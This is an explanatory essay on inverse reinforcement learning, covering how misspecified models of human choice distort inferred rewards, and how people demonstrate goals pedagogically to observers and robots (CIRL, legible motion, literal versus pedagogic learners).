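After 100 pooled observations, the estimate of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.20, so the observer is unsure whether the woman likes biscuits. After 10,000, the standard error is 0.02, and the extra data has made the observer nearly certain of the wrong answer, that she is close to indifferent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this kind of error behavioural misspecification, meaning that the agent does not choose in the way the observer's model assumes. The data still determine a reward under that model, but that reward may not be the agent's.

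Varying her belief works much better. An experimenter could have everyone leave the kitchen noisily on randomly chosen days and have a colleague stay in plain sight on the others. Choosing the days at random keeps her belief from being correlated with the hour, the room or how hungry she is. With a hundred observations of each kind, the experimenter would estimate her preference at about +2.20 when she thinks she is alone and −1.39 when she thinks someone is watching, with standard errors of 0.33 and 0.25. The experimenter would learn more about her from these 200 observations than from 10,000 pooled ones, but would still need to check that she had noticed who left and who stayed.

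Varying only the physical surroundings doesn't solve this problem. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that watching an agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition functions can determine its rewards up to a constant. That removes ambiguities such as potential shaping, but the proof assumes that the observer has the right model of how the agent chooses. An observer could watch the woman in ten different kitchens and still not learn why she leaves biscuits, if she thought someone was watching her in all ten.

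### Good predictions from the wrong reward

Steinhardt and Evans argue on the AI Alignment Forum that leaving out a mental state often doesn't make predictions much worse. The observer may therefore not notice the omission. IRL algorithms learn by predicting actions, and nobody observes rewards directly, so a model can predict very well and still be badly wrong about what someone wants.

In their example, a person does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would bring it below 99 per cent.

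The same thing happens in the kitchen if the woman nearly always thinks someone is watching, say on 99 per cent of occasions. An observer who ignores her belief and always predicts that she will leave the biscuit is right 79.3 per cent of the time. Knowing her belief would raise that to only 80.1 per cent. But the observer who ignores it would estimate her preference as −1.34, although her preference when alone is +2.20.

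Steinhardt and Evans list several things an observer may get wrong about an agent, including what it can do, what it knows and what it is planning. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours may conclude that she wanted a walk.

They also simulated an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. The observer knows how unpleasant the task is and has to infer how much Alice values finishing it. One observer assumed that Alice chooses optimally apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it was very confident that she did not care about the task. When she finished on the last day, its estimate returned to roughly its starting point, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. Another observer allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra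 weight to immediate costs and rewards, and never became confident that Alice didn't care. The first observer made two of the mistakes seen in the kitchen example, first inferring a false preference and then treating her behavior as noise.

Closer observation might reveal the truth, since people who work towards a goal behave differently in detail from people who enjoy the work. Steinhardt and Evans find this argument reasonable but not reassuring, because researchers once expected language models built on the tree structure of grammar to predict text better than models that only tracked sequences of words, and those researchers were wrong.

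### Which errors in the model of choice are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes an observer can afford. Let $f$ be the observer's model of how rewards produce behaviour, and $g$ the way the demonstrator really chooses. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function $R_h$ that explains the behaviour under its own model:

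$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward function. The error is harmless if every $R_h$ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, the two reward functions have the same best policies. Under the stronger one, they put all policies in the same order.

| The observer's error | Same best policies? | Same order of all policies? |
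|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model with the wrong temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann model, but the demonstrator's mistakes follow another pattern; she tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Yes | No guarantee |
| Perfect-choice model with any error about how she chooses | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Wrong discount factor | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Wrong transition function | No guarantee | No guarantee |

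As with the tea and coffee, a wrong temperature only rescales the reward. If the observer sets $\beta$ to 2 instead of 1, the inferred biscuit preferences halve to +1.10 and −0.69 but keep their signs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same for demonstrators observed across a range of environments. Its analysis also allows for a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task, as long as a single reward close to the true one explains her behavior in every environment.

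None of these guarantees covers an omitted belief. Skalse and Abate assume that the observer and the demonstrator work with the same list of states, but an observer who leaves out the woman's belief merges two states into one. In the merged state she takes the biscuit more often than not, although she prefers to leave it on half the occasions. No single reward for taking a biscuit in that kitchen explains both rates.

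Skalse and Abate (2024) found, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to a nearly correct reward, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they call very large.

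For example, if a man's discount factor is 0.9, a reward of 10 for reaching a bakery explains why he walks across a square to get there. A reward of 4,500 for reaching the square and a loss of 4,990 for continuing to the bakery explains it equally well, because the two reward functions are related by potential shaping and both give the walk a discounted total of 9. But if his discount factor is actually 0.91, the walk is worth about −41 under the second reward function, and he should stay at home.

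The same sensitivity applies to the transition function, which matters for agents that deal with other people. Their reactions to an action are part of what happens next, so an observer who misjudges those reactions even slightly has the wrong transition function.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as serious, because in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model, nearly opposite rewards can produce almost identical policies. The pooled biscuit estimate is a mild example, since a small change in the mix of occasions reverses its sign.

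These worst-case results cover every possible reward function, including the bizarre one with the square. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out such functions in advance might restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward is not among them. In their longer 2024 article, they also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of choice caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. So it is worth improving the model of the demonstrator, even though no realistic model will be exactly right.

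### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from ways of choosing

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone cannot determine both the reward and the model of choice. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

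Mindermann and Armstrong give the observer every advantage. It already knows what she would do in every state, so further observation adds nothing. In the kitchen, this means that the experiment with the noisy exits is complete and the observer knows exactly how her belief affects her choice. To keep things simple, suppose she always takes the biscuit when she thinks she is alone and always leaves it when she thinks someone is watching. All of these pairs fit:

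| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| She wants the biscuit but hates people seeing her take it | She does what serves her wants best |
| She wants nothing | She follows a fixed routine, whatever her wants |
| She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment | She picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment | She picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
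| She hates the biscuit but loves people seeing her take one | She does what serves her wants worst |

Most people would accept the first pair and find the rest absurd. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is a natural way to justify this. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a thing by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

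A little extra code can turn any compatible pair into her policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a little extra code can also turn the policy into the fixed routine, or into a reward or penalty for doing whatever she does. The absurd pairs built from these are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. The pair in which she hates biscuits and chooses badly is the sensible pair with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally simple.

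The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had a one-character name. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore consider only languages in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code to write.

They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to say, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and sometimes within one person, so a sensible pair must include choices about what counts as rational that her policy does not determine. If they are right, an observer who prefers simpler explanations will favour the absurd pairs. Even if they are wrong, the sensible pair only ties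 with the absurd ones, so the observer still cannot use simplicity to identify it.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help her. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy. Whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives that policy at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

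### What extra assumptions buy and cost

People constantly infer what others want and when they make mistakes, and these inferences often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Programmers can give an IRL program such assumptions too, but each has a drawback.

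| Assumption | What the observer gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses well apart from random slips | It can infer rewards from choices | Systematic lapses look like wants or noise, as with Alice |
| She has certain biases, or responds to certain beliefs about others | It can separate these from her wants | Someone has to decide what to include, and whatever they omit still distorts the result |
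| Her beliefs match the real probabilities | It can use the facts in place of her beliefs | It cannot allow for mistakes, such as missing the colleague behind the pantry door |
| Her goal is obvious in some tasks | It can learn how she chooses or what she believes | She may choose differently where her goal is unclear |
| One action has a known reward in each state | It can work out the rewards of the other actions | If the assumed reward is wrong, the others are wrong too |

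Rawat and Rust describe a study that used professional tennis players' choices of where to serve to infer what the players believed about their chances. The researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game, but few everyday situations have such a clear goal. Shah and colleagues tried learning the model of choice and the reward in separate steps, but they met significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate.

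Most of these approaches also assume that the person's policy, or way of choosing, is fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes this limitation in earlier methods of modelling human uncertainty and error, though it says those methods can improve reward inference. If the woman gradually learned that her colleagues didn't mind about the biscuits, such a method could mistake the change in her belief for a change in taste.

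Rawat and Rust warn that fixing the reward of one action at the wrong value can spoil predictions about new situations, even when the model fits the existing data perfectly. The −1.39 is only a difference between two rewards. If leaving the biscuit is always worth 0, taking it is worth 2.20 when she thinks she is alone and −1.39 when she thinks someone is watching, so an audience makes taking it less rewarding. But taking it could be worth 2.20 in both cases, with leaving it worth 3.58 when she thinks someone is watching, because she enjoys looking considerate. Both accounts predict the same choices about the biscuit.

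The two accounts differ on whether she would rather have company. On the first, she can get at most 2.20 alone and 0 with an audience, so she should go to the kitchen when it is empty. On the second, she can get 3.58 with an audience, so she should go when it is busy. An observer could test the accounts by watching when she goes, but this assumes that she goes when she expects to be better off.

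## How do people act when they want their goal to be understood?

The woman in the office kitchen may leave the biscuit because she doesn't want anyone to see her take it. But people often act so that an observer can tell what their goal is. Someone cooking chicken for dinner washes her hands and carries on. But if a beginner is watching, she may wash them slowly and in plain view, so that he learns to keep raw meat away from other food.

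*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts a literal demonstrator, who just performs the task, with a pedagogic demonstrator, who chooses actions that teach the observer her goal. Designers of inverse reinforcement learning programs usually assume that the demonstrator is literal.

### From doing to showing

The model starts with someone who is only doing the task. She follows a Boltzmann policy $\pi$, and each action has a certain result. The probability that she takes a path $j$, a sequence of states and actions, is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

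$$P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t; R)$$

An observer who believes that she is only doing the task can infer her reward function by Bayesian IRL. Once he has seen the path, his belief in each reward function is

$$b(R \mid j) \;\propto\; P(R)\,P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R)$$

A demonstrator who wants to show her goal considers what this observer would conclude from each path she could take. She favours the paths that would lead him to the right reward function:

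$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \;\propto\; b(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

$\alpha$ sets how strongly she favours more informative paths. At $\alpha = 0$ she picks a path at random, and as $\alpha$ grows she gets closer to always picking the most informative one. So her choice depends on how she thinks the observer interprets people who are not trying to show him anything.

Ho and colleagues took the idea from research on teaching by example. A teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" could give the examples 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. Someone drawing even numbers at random from a finite list, with repeats allowed, would be equally likely to produce either sequence. But a learner who saw the first would probably think the teacher meant the number 2.

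### A grid with two goals

An appendix to the 2016 paper applies the model to a grid three squares wide and two squares high. The demonstrator starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the two possible goals are X in the top left corner and Y in the top right. She can reach X by an outer path, left and then up, or by an inner path, up and then left. Both take two steps, so someone who is only doing the task has no reason to prefer either. But going up, unlike going left, is also a good way to start towards Y.

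For example, suppose that the goal is worth 10, that entering the wrong corner ends the walk with nothing, and that $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$. Applying the three formulas to the first step alone gives these figures for a demonstrator whose goal is X:

| First step | Probability when doing | Observer's belief in X afterwards | Probability when showing, α = 1 | Probability when showing, α = 5 |
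|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 46% | 85% | 56% | 93% |
| Up | 46% | 50% | 33% | 7% |
| Right | 8% | 15% | 10% | 0% |

A demonstrator who is heading for X and wants the observer to know it steps left. Only 8 per cent of people heading for Y would start that way, so the observer can be fairly sure that her goal is X. He would learn nothing about the goal from a step up.

Ho and colleagues prove a similar result for the complete two-step paths, where the observer also sees her arrive. For the proof, they assume that someone heading for X takes the outer path at least as often as the inner one, and that someone heading for Y who ends up at X by mistake is more likely to have come by the inner path.

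The last formula contains no reward, so a demonstrator who is showing ignores the rewards and penalties along her path. With $\alpha = 1$, she even steps right, away from her goal, slightly more often than someone who is only doing the task.

### Two experiments on showing

The first experiment used a larger grid with three possible goals. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 59. Participants in the doing group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Those in the showing group earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who did not know where the reward was, did after watching them.

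For two of the goals, one way of approaching the goal was better at ruling out the others. Participants used it more often when showing (1.82 of 3 trials on average) than when doing (1.05), even though entering the goal would have revealed it anyway.

The model predicted no difference between the groups for the third goal, but there was one. Participants in the showing group changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 in the doing group. Ho and colleagues noticed this swerving when they looked at the paths, and suggest it may have been a way to signal a direct move towards the goal. The model captures only some of the ways people try to make a goal clear.

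In the second experiment, the observer could see the goal but needed to learn which parts of the grid were dangerous. White squares were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan were each either safe or lost the player 2 points a step, which made eight possible reward functions. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Ho and colleagues told every participant which colours were safe, and told the showing group that another person would learn from watching their path and then use that knowledge on a different grid. They analysed data from 58 people.

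| Average per participant | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Share of steps on coloured squares, once on one | 82% | 87% |
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |

People doing the task took short routes to the goal, while people showing it went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on them when white squares were available, and sometimes walked back and forth where two safe colours met. The two groups earned the same reward, as expected when extra steps on safe squares carried no penalty. The experiment therefore does not show how much people would give up to be understood.

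Random wandering would also produce detours and returns. To test whether it explained the showing group's behavior, Ho and colleagues fitted a Boltzmann policy to that group, using whatever noise level gave the best fit. The model of showing still fitted the group better, although the Boltzmann policy was the better fit for the doing group.

### Why standard IRL learns more from showing

Ho and colleagues then gave the participants' paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that every demonstrator was only doing the task. That assumption was wrong for the half who were showing, yet the algorithm recovered the true rewards better from their paths than from the others'. The same was true of paths generated by the two models.

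This looks like an exception to the results on misspecification, in which a wrong model of the demonstrator's choices could lead to badly wrong rewards. The pedagogic demonstrator picks her path so that an observer who takes it literally will reach the right answer, and the algorithm does take it literally. For example, walking straight to the goal over white squares may give the algorithm no evidence about whether purple squares are safe, while pacing up and down on purple gives it good evidence that they are.

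The error could still do harm if the demonstrator expected a cleverer audience, or had some other aim than teaching.

### Planning for the world and the observer together

A father who ties his daughter's shoes while she watches wants the shoes tied and wants her to learn how to tie them. The 2016 model of showing includes only the second aim. It also chooses among complete paths listed in advance, so it has trouble with long, repetitive demonstrations and cannot handle actions with uncertain results.

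Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced it with a model of belief-directed planning. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, developed the model further and tested it in new experiments. The demonstrator plans over the physical state $s$ and the observer's belief $b$ together. If $b(R)$ is the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function before a step, and $b'(R)$ is the probability afterwards, the value of an action is

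$$Q(s,b,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s') + \kappa\,\big(b'(R) - b(R)\big) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',b',a')\Big]$$

The observer updates his belief about the demonstrator's goal by Bayes' rule, as if she were only doing the task. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much she cares about informing him. When $\kappa = 0$, she is a literal demonstrator.

Suppose a loop over two safe colours loses her 2 points for the extra time and raises the observer's belief in the true reward function from 0.6 to 0.9. If $\kappa = 10$, the change in belief is worth 3 points, so she makes the loop. A second loop could raise his belief by at most 0.1, which is worth 1 point, so she goes on to the goal.

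A person who wants her goal to be understood is a mind-modelling agent who models the observer's mind. Her policy is $\pi(a \mid s, b)$, so her action $a$ depends on both her state $s$ and the observer's belief $b$. She may turn back from a square and later walk on from the same square because the observer's belief has changed.

If a demonstrator wanted to hide her intentions or make a good impression, the same equation would apply, with a different target for the belief term.

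The 2018 paper tested the model on the coloured-squares data from 2016. Including planning for the observer's beliefs significantly improved the fit for seven of the eight reward functions in the showing group and for one in the doing group. *Communication in Action* refitted the model to each participant separately and estimated the average weight on the observer's belief at 5.3 for showing and 2.6 for doing. Both are better analyses of data from the same 58 people, so they do not count as replications.

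### Does showing help people learn?

The two later papers also report what human observers learned from the 464 paths in that dataset. Each new participant watched one path and judged whether each colour was safe. The experimenters told half of the participants nothing about the demonstrator's aims, and told the other half that she knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe.

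Observers learned more from paths that demonstrators meant to be informative. The odds of a correct judgement (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.5 times as high as for ordinary paths, which would raise a person's accuracy from 75 per cent to about 82 per cent. Telling observers that the demonstrator was teaching multiplied the odds by only 1.14, which would raise the same person's accuracy from 75 per cent to about 77 per cent.

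When the experimenters told observers that the demonstrator was teaching, the observers' confidence rose about as much as it did when she really was teaching, but their accuracy improved much less. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence rose 3.6 points with the instruction and 3.3 points with real teaching.

### Taking risks to be understood

People could use the coloured squares to show what they knew without penalty, but in a new experiment in *Communication in Action*, doing so lost them points. Participants had to reach a goal worth 50 points, and they lost 1 point for every step and 10 for landing on a red square. Green squares could move them two squares forward instead of one. This happened 75% of the time in rounds where the green squares were strong and 25% of the time in rounds where they were weak.

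The experimenters told all 80 participants which kind they had. Of these, 41 also had to show a partner which kind it was, and they gained 50 points if the partner worked it out and lost 50 if the partner didn't.

One way to show a partner that the green squares are strong is to jump often and let the partner count the results. A subtler way is to jump when a red square is next. From a strong green square, the jump lands on red one time in four, for an expected loss of 2.5 points. From a weak one, the expected loss is 7.5 points. If walking round takes four extra steps, only someone who knows that the green squares are strong should jump. To a partner who understands this, the decision to jump suggests that the squares are strong, even if the jump fails, although the failure itself is evidence that they are weak.

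Ho and colleagues tested whether demonstrators expect an observer to reason about intentions. They first simulated a demonstrator whose observer only counts how far each jump goes. She jumped more than someone who was just doing the task, but had no reason to take more risks. When the simulated observer also inferred what she was trying to do, she took more risky jumps as well. People in the showing group did both, making 0.71 more jumps per round than the doing group, and the odds that any given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high.

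This is better evidence of belief-directed planning than the loops, because a demonstrator who wanted only to show how the squares behave could have used safe jumps. The model comparison is harder to interpret, because belief-directed planning also fitted the doing group significantly better than ordinary planning did, although nobody had asked that group to communicate. The improvement was much larger for the showing group, but a flexible model may also fit quirks in people's choices that are unrelated to communication.

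Another 320 people watched the recordings and judged whether the green squares were strong or weak. The odds of a correct answer were more than twice as high for recordings of showing. This time, knowing that the demonstrator was trying to communicate made no detectable difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that this knowledge could help only a little because there were two possible answers instead of eight.

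### Legible robots

Roboticists had already studied this problem from the demonstrator's side. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. A motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the motion. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

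Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* gives the example of a robot arm reaching for the right-hand object on a table. The predictable reach leaves some doubt at first about which object the robot is reaching for. Swinging the arm further to the right than necessary makes the goal clear sooner.

Such exaggeration helps only up to a point. The algorithm in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) deliberately departs from the path an observer would expect, but only within a set distance. In tests with novice users, motion within this limit was significantly more legible, while motion beyond it was confusing and left users less confident that they knew the robot's intent. The 2016 model of showing similarly considers only paths that a literal demonstrator would take with some minimum probability.

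Dragan (2015) found in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that when people and robots did a physical task together, predictable and legible motion improved performance and made people trust the robot more. She also extended the method to deception, in which the robot moves so that the observer infers the wrong goal.

### How can an observer tell showing from doing?

An observer who doesn't know whether someone is showing or doing can infer that too. In the two-goal grid, suppose he thinks showing and doing are equally likely and has no idea which corner the demonstrator wants. With $\alpha = 5$, the probability that she is showing rises from 50 to 63 per cent if she steps sideways and falls to 13 per cent if she steps up. One sideways step is weak evidence of showing, because people who are only doing the task often step sideways too.

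Longer paths contain more evidence. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer of this kind and gave it their human participants' paths. On average, it assigned a probability to communication that was about 9 percentage points higher for people showing the coloured squares than for people doing the task. With the green jumping squares, the difference was about 17 points.

People usually have other cues, such as looking at the learner, calling her name or saying "watch this", and even young children respond to them. *Communication in Action* re-examines an experiment by Butler and Markman in which a magnetic block picked up some paperclips while an adult tidied up. The adult dropped the block on the paperclips by accident, placed it on them deliberately, or said "Look, watch this" before placing it. The children then received similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds tried hardest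 to pick up paperclips with these blocks if the adult had addressed them first. For the other four-year-olds, it made no detectable difference whether the adult had dropped the block or placed it deliberately. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

In another experiment, Király, Csibra and Gergely showed infants an adult switching on a light with her head. If she had called the infant's name first, infants copied the head movement more often when her hands had been free than when she had been holding a blanket around herself. Without that cue, the experimenters found no such difference. An adult who is teaching and has her hands free presumably uses her head because the head matters. Ho and colleagues built versions of their model that reproduce both results, but they did so after the results were known.

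Adults can also recognise communication without eye contact or familiar gestures. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, asked participants to watch a dot representing a person walking, seen from above, and judge whether the person was trying to communicate with someone overhead. The further a path departed from the shortest route, the more communicative it seemed, with a correlation of 0.80 in the original study and 0.87 in a replication. Repeating a movement also raised the ratings.

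These judgements depended on the surroundings as well as the path. When Royka and colleagues added barriers that explained why someone would walk that way, the average rating of the same movements fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7.

Royka and colleagues argue that people see a movement as communicative when no physical goal would explain it. Someone who zigzags towards a door is inefficient, but she is still plainly going to the door. They modelled this by using goal inference to check whether any possible destination made the walker's path likely. The model's predictions correlated at 0.77 with people's ratings of how communicative the paths were. The predictions were too low for paths that retraced themselves and too high for paths that wandered towards one part of the area. Royka and colleagues take this to mean that people also care how quickly a movement reveals that it has no physical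 goal.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) considers only physical goals. If none of them explains a path, the algorithm can only choose the one that fits best or treat the demonstrator's actions as very noisy.

A strange movement may have explanations other than communication. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* (2023) notes that adults often explain an inefficient movement by assuming that the movement itself is the goal, as in dancing. Royka and colleagues tested whether their participants had chosen communication only because they could think of no other explanation. Another group saw the same paths in a setting where communication was unlikely, and explained the odd paths about as easily as the ordinary ones. In the replication, odd paths may have been slightly harder to explain, but this link was much weaker than the one between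 odd paths and communication.

People can use these expectations to send messages without a shared code. In *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* (Buidze, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), a sender moved across a grid to her own goal and had to show a partner where his goal was on the way. If he found it, the pair earned 10 points minus one for each step she took. Most often, the sender stepped off her direct route onto his goal and then stepped back. Partners understood this 87 per cent of the time in one sample and 88 per cent in another. When the sender passed through the partner's goal without doing anything unusual, partners succeeded 42 and 29 per cent of the time. Part of this gap is due to the layout, because senders passed through more often when the partner's goal lay on their direct route, where it was harder to point out.

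Acting unusually is not enough to make a goal understood. In *Communicating through Acting*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) filmed an actress making the same 30 gestures, such as drinking from a mug, in three settings. Thirty participants rated how communicative each video was and described what she was doing.

| Where the object was | Communicative rating, out of 7 | Participants who named the action correctly |
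|---|---|---|
| In her hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| Within reach but untouched | 5.29 | 85% |
| Absent | 3.87 | 42% |

Participants rated the gesture with no mug as the least communicative. If they inferred communication only because a movement achieved nothing physical, they should have rated it at least as high as the gesture with a mug on the table. They seem to have needed both to recognise the action and to see that the woman in the video wasn't really performing it. However, Gong and colleagues let participants decide what "communicative" meant, and some may have rated how clearly the video conveyed an action.

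An observer who looks for odd movements will also miss demonstrations that take no extra effort. In the two-goal grid, the outer path is as short as the inner one, and in the first 2016 experiment, people who were only doing the task chose the more informative approach about a third of the time. Such a path reveals the goal well but gives little sign that the person meant to reveal it. An observer who wrongly guesses that the person is teaching may read too much into the route.

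## Should a learning system assume that people are teaching it?

A person who sees someone take an odd path can look for clues that the path is meant as a lesson, but a robot's designer often has to decide beforehand how the robot will interpret the people it watches. A robot that mistakes a lesson for ordinary behaviour misses some of what it could learn, while the opposite mistake may lead it to learn things that are false.

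### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a prior over it and learns about it from the human's actions.

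The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should help her get coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. She does better when the robot understands her, so she has a reason to teach it even though her reward function doesn't include teaching.

In one of their examples, an office worker values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that she very slightly prefers staples:

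| She makes | Value of her items | The robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

A literal demonstrator makes two staples, because that is best on her own turn. A robot using ordinary IRL can't tell from this whether her preference is slight or strong, so it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.10 from what the robot does next. In the best solution she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a literal demonstrator does so only at exactly 0.5. So she may do better by not demonstrating literally, even when the robot expects her to.

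Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid before the robot takes over. The literal demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while the instructive one also visited the other good area. Across 500 random reward functions, a robot using standard IRL lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after literal ones. It learned best when it expected the human's choices to be moderately noisy, because a robot can infer less from choices it expects to be random or perfect.

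### Robots that expect a lesson

The robot in those simulations still took the human literally. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, let both sides adapt. Their human follows a Boltzmann policy, but the value of her action now depends on the robot's belief $b$ about her goal. The robot uses that same policy to update its belief:

$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)} \qquad b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

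Each formula depends on the other, because $Q$ includes the effect of the new belief $b'$ on what the robot does later. The solution is an equilibrium in which the human chooses well given how the robot interprets her, and the robot interprets her correctly given how she chooses. Fisac and colleagues call such a robot pragmatic; it is also called pedagogic. A literal robot, by contrast, assumes that the human is only doing the task.

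In their simulated kitchen, the human wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. She acts the same way with the literal robot and the pedagogic robot, but only the pedagogic robot works out that she wants soup. It infers this because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach.

With four possible recipes, the two approaches cooked the right meal this often:

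| Simulated human | Standard IRL | Pedagogic human and robot |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Less noisy (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The simulated humans in the last column choose exactly as the robot is programmed to assume, so these results show how much the assumption helps when it is correct, but not whether it is correct for real people.

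Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, found a similar benefit when one simulated robot taught another to arrange blocks. Suppose a green block stands next to a red one and the goal is to put the blue block near the green one. Moving the blue block there also puts it near the red one, so the demonstration is ambiguous. A pedagogic teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead. Pairs trained to recognise goals from their own movements learned faster than ordinary pairs, especially from few demonstrations, though both teacher and learner were again artificial.

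An equilibrium also depends on a shared convention. If a human can press a blue or a red button, the obvious convention is that pressing blue means the human wants the blue object. The reverse would work equally well if both sides followed it. Fisac and colleagues expect people to adopt the obvious convention, but the robot has to adopt it too.

Computation is a further obstacle. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computation by an exponential factor, and teaching behaviour still emerged in the larger problems they could then solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses a much larger problem, with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. For simplicity, it assumes that the human's choices depend only on the state and her goal. Such a human could favour informative actions, but she couldn't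 adapt them to what the assistant had already learned.

### The grass example

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which assumption is safer when the designer doesn't know whether people will teach. In their example, a robot needs to learn whether it may walk on some grass. It knows that pavement is always allowed, and it watches a person cross.

If grass is forbidden, everyone uses the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses grass or pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds. Seeing someone on the grass settles the matter for either robot. If the person uses the pavement, the literal robot's probability that grass is allowed becomes

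$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 1} = \frac13$$

For the pedagogic robot, the first $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12$ becomes $\tfrac12 \times 0$, because a teacher would never use the pavement if grass were allowed. The probability that grass is allowed therefore drops to 0.

A pedagogic robot that watches a literal person can therefore draw too strong a conclusion. If she happens to use the pavement when grass is also allowed, the robot becomes certain that grass is forbidden. It can't correct this mistake later, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from 0.

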